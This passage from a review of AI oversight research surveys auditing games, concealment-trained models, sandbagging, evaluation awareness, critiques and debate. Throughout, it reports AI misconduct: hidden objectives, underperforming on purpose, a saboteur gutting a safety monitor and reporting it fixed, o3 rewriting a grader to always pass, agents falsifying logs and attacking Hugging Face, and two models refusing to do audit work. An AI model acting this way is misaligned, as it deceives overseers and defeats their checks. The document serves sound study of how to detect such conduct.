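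Once researchers know about the shared theory, they can include it in the calculation above. Safety engineers already draw up networks showing which evidence depends on which assumptions. Dependence that nobody has noticed is harder to handle. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, there are three facts to record, namely how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but any two together determine the third.

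AI research could make such connections more common, because agents with the same weights and training data may share the same blind spots. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found between AI reviewers suggests this, although they measured shared criticisms, which may be correct, rather than shared mistakes. People could try to simplify the problem by basing the assessment on a few key studies, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which studies matter.

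Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how often any of this would lead to a wrong assessment, though they do not estimate it themselves. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with the help of AI. In another, agents work on questions that researchers have answered since the agents' training data ended, so the graders know the answers and the agents do not. Planted errors are easier to count, but the second design tests the concern more directly because it can reveal unintended mistakes.

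## How well can a weaker auditor detect misconduct by a stronger system?

An audit can show that a program is wrong without showing why. If the model that wrote Program B never learned the century rule, its developers can fix the problem with better training. If the model knew the rule and left it out, they have a much more serious problem, even though the program is identical. An auditor has to examine the model as well as the program to tell these cases apart.

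An auditor can use four kinds of evidence. Transcripts record the requests a system received, its actions and often its written reasoning. Tests show how the system behaves in situations the auditor sets up. Its training data may contain the source of bad behavior, and its internal activations may carry information that never appears in its answers.

Researchers have no verified answer for what a real model conceals, so they run *auditing games*, in which one team trains a known fault into a model and another team tries to find it.

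### A planted objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who trained a model to please reward models instead of people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), describes the training. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and some were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide this. An auditor might easily notice chocolate where it didn't belong, but had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviors to win.

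Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. The successful teams could test its behaviour, inspect its internals and analyse its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

Teams also differ in skill, so one team's failure is weak evidence about how much access matters. AI auditors make the comparison easier because researchers can run the same auditor many times with different tools. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an AI investigator solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the model's internals were again the most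 important tools. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, so the figures may be too high.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the data helped so much because their AI auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately when it could search only the data from the first stage. It did worse with the data from every stage because it assumed the fault came from the later training and mostly searched there.

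A real model's data may contain no such document. Wen and colleagues trained models that learned to mislead raters from rewards alone, so an auditor would have had to infer the behavior from thousands of rewarded answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built a tool in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. With this tool, AI auditors could find the hidden objective without seeing any of the audited model's training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

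The descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. The researchers therefore trust recurring themes more than details, and use other methods to check what the descriptions suggest. The auditor in this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also stronger than its target, a version of the much older Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Models trained to hide

Auditors do much worse when a model has been thoroughly trained in concealment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model from the Marks game using an openly available model. At first, an automated interrogator could get the new model to reveal its objective. After training against such interrogations, it almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. Having the model continue a sentence about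 "the assistant" in the third person had exposed relevant information in 11.4% of attempts on the original model, but it failed on the new one.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the most effective tool, a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals helped less.

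The average combines very different results for different kinds of training. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool's success rate was above 80%. For models that had learned from examples and then had the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. A model that picks up a bad habit in ordinary training probably learns it from examples or rewards, so the less encouraging result may be more relevant. The investigator also had ten guesses per run and knew that every model had a hidden behaviour.

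Real auditors do not know that, and may accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute that included this risk. *Sandbagging* means concealing one's true abilities, for example to look less dangerous in a safety test. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three that were harmless. It trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, and it could add distracting quirks, such as double negatives, to any of the five models.

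After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

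Such training may still be useful, because developers can train every model this way and then measure its full ability without deciding which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging they trained into models directly may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. The game also involved only five models and one team of auditors.

### When a model recognises a test

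Conclusions from a sample hold only if the cases the auditor checks resemble the unchecked ones. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can lead an audit to underestimate or overestimate misconduct. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

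In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. An auditor who tested only with the benchmark sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

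peralice was also briefly misled while checking the results. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed from those in the code.

Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its performance in one direction if the description was right and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. A model's score may therefore partly reflect how well it guesses what the test measures.

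*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, gives mixed evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. It reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But obvious hazards could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that it was supposed to pour the liquid and did so.

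Auditors cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their activation reader, which describes a model's activations in words, to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 tests. In ten of these, the descriptions suggested that the model had recognised the test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never said so. In one scenario, the model declined to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The measure works better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one, because nobody can observe what the model believes.

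Anthropic now uses similar methods in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. If the model behaved better because it recognised the test, the audit was too favourable, but we cannot tell that from the 43% figure alone.

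Training against misconduct can add to the uncertainty. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. The paper argues that developers should narrow their safety claims when behaviour is known to depend on the setting. Good behaviour in tests would support a claim about similar settings, but not about every use of the model.

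### More transcripts than anyone can read

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, but there are too many for people to read. AI can read them, but its summaries may omit important evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to evade audits, and added two harmless versions. An AI agent tested all five. Bowman then had two hours to review the results and classified every model correctly.

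The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but these were lost among thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed more ordinary erratic behaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a model assigned to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that it was fixed. Anyone who can read code would recognise this as a serious fault, so the difficulty was in finding the right transcript.

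A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through a shared message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

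The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word). Even if each had been only a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read each transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

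The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents looked for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

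Some questions were still easy to answer, such as how complete the transcripts were. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A clerk could do this kind of check, because it takes no judgement about what a message means.

The investigators had more difficulty confirming that the records were accurate. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified as experiments. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on a log has to consider whether the system being audited could have altered it.

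The investigators were most worried about their own AI assistants, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable about deception or made the agents seem more impressive than they were. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught them.

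These problems affect some findings more than others. If an assistant points to a message in which one agent gives another a task, a person can check by reading the message. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people depends much more on the assistants, because they had to recognise such reasoning wherever it occurred. The investigators said their scans could not rule out stronger examples.

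The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, and the investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, it invited them back twice and provided a much broader set, which led them to revise the report substantially. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI assistants' errors, but that they could not have done the investigation in six days without AI.

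### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well several AI models could detect misconduct in agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had changed the grading function so that it always passed. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts when given METR's original instructions.

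Most transcripts contain no misconduct, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 1% of 100,000 transcripts contain misconduct, an auditor that catches 80% of them finds 800 of the 1,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950. The table shows how the result changes with the share of transcripts that contain misconduct.

| Bad transcripts | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
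|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

In the middle row, a person who reads only flagged transcripts finds misconduct 14 times as often as one who reads at random. But at ten minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would take about 960 hours, and the auditor would still miss 200 bad transcripts. An auditor with a higher threshold for flagging would raise fewer false alarms but miss more misconduct.

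Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable when it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second conclusion is doubtful when misconduct is rare. In the 1% example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and developers can calculate the true share of misconduct from that figure only if they know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If they believed the rate was 4% when it was actually 5%, they would estimate that 2.3% of transcripts contained misconduct, and if they believed it was 5.75%, they would estimate that none did. Having people check a random sample of the flagged transcripts would reduce this problem, provided those people can recognise misconduct.

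The published detection rates also depend on the reviewers' ability to recognise misconduct. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to underperform, so they had evidence besides the transcript of what it was doing. But for misconduct that nobody asked for, the labels depend on what the reviewers noticed. Suppose they recognised 1,000 bad transcripts but labelled another 500 as faultless. An auditor that caught 800 of the first group and none of the second would have a measured detection rate of 80% but a true rate of 53%. A better auditor that also caught the 500 would appear to have raised 500 more false alarms.

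## How far does help from AI extend what raters and auditors can judge?

OpenAI's investigators needed AI assistants to get through the agents' transcripts, but they took some time to notice the assistants' errors. Anyone who uses AI to judge AI faces this trade-off. The help is worth having only if people can judge it more easily than the original work.

### Critiques

The simplest kind of help is a critique, a model's written account of an output's faults. In their 2022 study of people evaluating summaries, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write such critiques. In one example from their data, a summary says a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. This gives the rater a specific claim to check, and a rater who has the story can confirm it in seconds.

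People who saw critiques written by models found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that someone had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising them. The models' ability to describe a flaw did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones, so even the large models probably had relevant knowledge that never reached the raters.

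Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, on people's rankings of critiques. A rater who cannot judge a program may also be unable to judge a critique of it, so contractors first planted a subtle bug in each program. They then knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were better.

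CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also raised more trivial or imaginary problems than they did. Longer critiques tended to identify more real bugs but also more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they removed some of its false claims.

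The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked supposedly flawless answers down that heavily only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so the gap reflects that selection as well as any help from the critiques. Some raters may also have believed a false critique. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on assisted ratings produces a better model, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

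OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code, which helps it find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. It reviews every change to the company's own code. OpenAI's Maja Trębacz reports in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer are positive, but approval is weak evidence of accuracy. The same Codex model both writes and reviews code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes when writing.

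AI critiques can also make raters' errors less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, but if a shared critique makes raters' scores converge, a majority vote among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

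Critiques can help both raters and auditors, but they help auditors more, because an auditor needs only one objection that holds up.

### Evidence or verdicts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how much of a model's reasoning to show. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI model with web search doing the same task was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average participant.

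But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of participants was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the model's output for these difficult sentences. Only the version with search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this version were right 79.3% of the time, up from 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the model was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

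The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters saw quotations. In a later round, when the raters had more experience, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult ones. Showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Quotations can help raters and auditors who can tell whether a quotation supports the claim. It is reasonable to expect this for a sentence about history, but less so for a step in a proof. The experiment also could not cover claims that careful human raters get wrong, because such raters supplied its gold labels.

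### Checking the model or deferring to it

People who do better with an assistant are not necessarily checking its work. Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions and long stories that they could not easily handle alone, and let them talk to an unreliable AI model. The table shows how often the people and the model were right.

| | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
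| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best method of prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. For each task, the researchers excluded one of the five participants for doing better unaided than the model, so only four people's results counted. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible with a system that nobody could check.

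Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had talked to the model less, and those who did not talk to it at all did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could produce almost exactly the score that participants achieved with help. If they knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 57% unaided. If they accepted the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score 76%. The match may be partly luck, since the model could have been less accurate on questions that people found hard. Long conversations may also simply be a sign that a question was hard.

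The strategy is useful for passing exams but provides no oversight. As models improve, the person knows better on fewer questions, and on all the others the person approves whatever the model says. The strategy explains less about how participants handled the stories, which they had no time to read. They asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them, much like the people Jain and colleagues helped by providing evidence.

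In a larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of suggested research questions from GPT-4.

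People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Anyone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the lack of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But finding no contradiction supports an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert see the model's mistakes.

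This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and trust information that supports what one already believes. Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research was of some use. The results cover only simple forms of help and an old model, but the same bias could affect auditors, who normally know a system's conclusion before they start checking it and may have good reason to think the system is usually right.

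### One adviser or two

Debate is meant to counter this bias by giving the judge a second adviser who looks for flaws in the first one's answer. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

Early experiments with debate produced mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) let advisers read a story that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than with one adviser. Zhang and colleagues note that human advisers defending wrong answers had often obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the story can quote the passage the first adviser left out. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the judge could see everything.

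The comparison with consultancy can also overstate the benefit of debate. In many experiments, researchers make the single adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts the adviser completely scores 50%. Real assistants usually give the answer they rate most likely to be correct. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method helped human judges do better than a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

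The largest recent experiment with people doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers also assigned the single adviser's position. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Among judges who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

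The improvement after debate is encouraging because it went against what many judges believed. But 57.6% is not far above chance, and the formula for a single choice converts it to less than 0.02 bits. The percentages also imply only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

Developers could get more accurate answers from such judgements by selecting or combining them. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. Group votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

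AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, compared with having one adviser defend its own answer. In those three, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

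Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one pairing of critic and judge where debate didn't help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead. The study tested only five pairings, and in each the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the researchers cannot separate their effects.

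They also found that the critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so debate in these tests was hardly more than a critique from an independent model.

The hidden-story experiments show that a second adviser can bring out evidence, and those with programs and puzzles show that a better critic can help with reasoning the judge can follow. Neither set shows that debate works when the judge cannot follow the decisive step. Debate can supply labels for training as well as findings for an audit, but training gives debaters an incentive to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another study they cite, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

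### As the capability gap widens

An oversight method that works on a system slightly stronger than the overseer may fail on a much stronger one. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 with four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given difference in Elo rating, but the overseer succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

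One response is *nested oversight*, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system and then use it to supervise the next. Leike hopes to do this with alignment research. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed, and a failure at any step can undermine the rest.

Suppose the final system is 800 Elo points stronger than the people supervising it, and the overseer's role is worth 400 points because finding a flaw is easier than hiding one. If the steps are independent, the standard Elo formula gives the following chances.

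| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

In this invented example, four steps succeed more often than one or eight, but they still fail two times out of three. If better critiques or tools raised the value of the overseer's role to 600 points, four steps would succeed 68% of the time. The calculation applies to both raters and auditors, and assumes that someone can tell whether a step has succeeded. If no one can, people may hand over oversight to a system that has already misled them.

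### Do other models make different mistakes?

A critic helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it criticises. In Zietsman's experiments, code reviewers from different companies missed some of the same bugs, and Kim and colleagues found that AI reviews of scientific papers overlapped much more than human reviews did.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how well one model can flag another's errors. The second model assigns a probability to each word of the first model's answer, which requires no human labeling. A low probability indicates that the models disagree.

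On exam questions, this signal ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The first model's own uncertainty did so 59% of the time, because the model is often confident when it is wrong. Models of similar size from different families checked each other as well as much stronger models did, but on general-knowledge questions stronger checkers usually did better. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers to general-knowledge questions, the signal scored 42%, worse than chance, apparently because the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge.

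All the models were small, and Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker weaker than the model it checked. A weak checker might assign a correct answer low probability because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The signal is most useful to auditors for deciding which answers to examine first, since it gives no reason for suspicion that a person could check. Finding out whether two models share mistakes also requires gold labels for a sample of answers.

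Carro and colleagues found a related benefit of variety when AI judges discussed their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges in mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the difference.

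### Training on what people can judge

Developers could also try to do without judgements on the hardest tasks. In *weak-to-strong training*, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest that this may work by drawing out knowledge the strong model already has. A related approach is to train an evaluator on easy problems, which people can label reliably, and then use it on harder ones.

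Suppose a model already knows the century rule for leap years, and its developers train it on simple date programs that raters can judge correctly. The developers hope it learns to write correct programs, and so applies the rule to a lease that runs past 2100. But it could instead learn to write programs that pass the raters' tests. If the raters never test a date after 2099, both lessons fit the training data equally well.

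A strong model may average out its supervisor's scattered mistakes, as the networks in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment did, but not consistent ones. Weak-to-strong training can produce a better reward model for comparisons or a better auditing model. It still needs people to judge the easier tasks well, and developers need some harder tasks with gold labels to check whether the model learned the task itself or its supervisor's consistent mistakes.

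### Asking specialists what is not the answer

A specialist may be able to rule out a wrong answer even if nobody can give the right one. For example, a cardiologist can often tell that a patient does not have a heart condition without knowing what is wrong. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the option that was ruled out. Then:

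estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a wrong answer is the ruled-out option a third of the time. If the system picks the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, it is wrong on about 30%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 70%.

Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the right answer, so the method needs more judgements. It takes n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy) of these judgements to match the precision of n ordinary labels. That is about four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many for a system that is right 20% of the time with K = 16 options.

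Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard exams and on medical and financial texts. They simulated the specialists by generating judgements from the known right answers, so the judgements were always correct. The estimates were usually close to the accuracy on the full set of labels, especially when combined with some ordinary labels. The researchers also used the estimates to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs outperformed ones written by people.

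Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If specialists in the four-option example wrongly ruled out their own field in 5% of the cases that belonged to it, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 67%.

The method suits an audit of a system's overall accuracy, and developers could use it to compare two systems. It does not identify which individual answers are right, so a rater cannot use it to choose between two diagnoses. The question must also have a fixed list of possible answers, each within at least one specialist's field. Yin and colleagues propose using the method to locate software bugs by asking each engineer whether the cause lies in their component. But if the bug comes from the interaction of two components that each work correctly, every engineer may correctly rule out their own.
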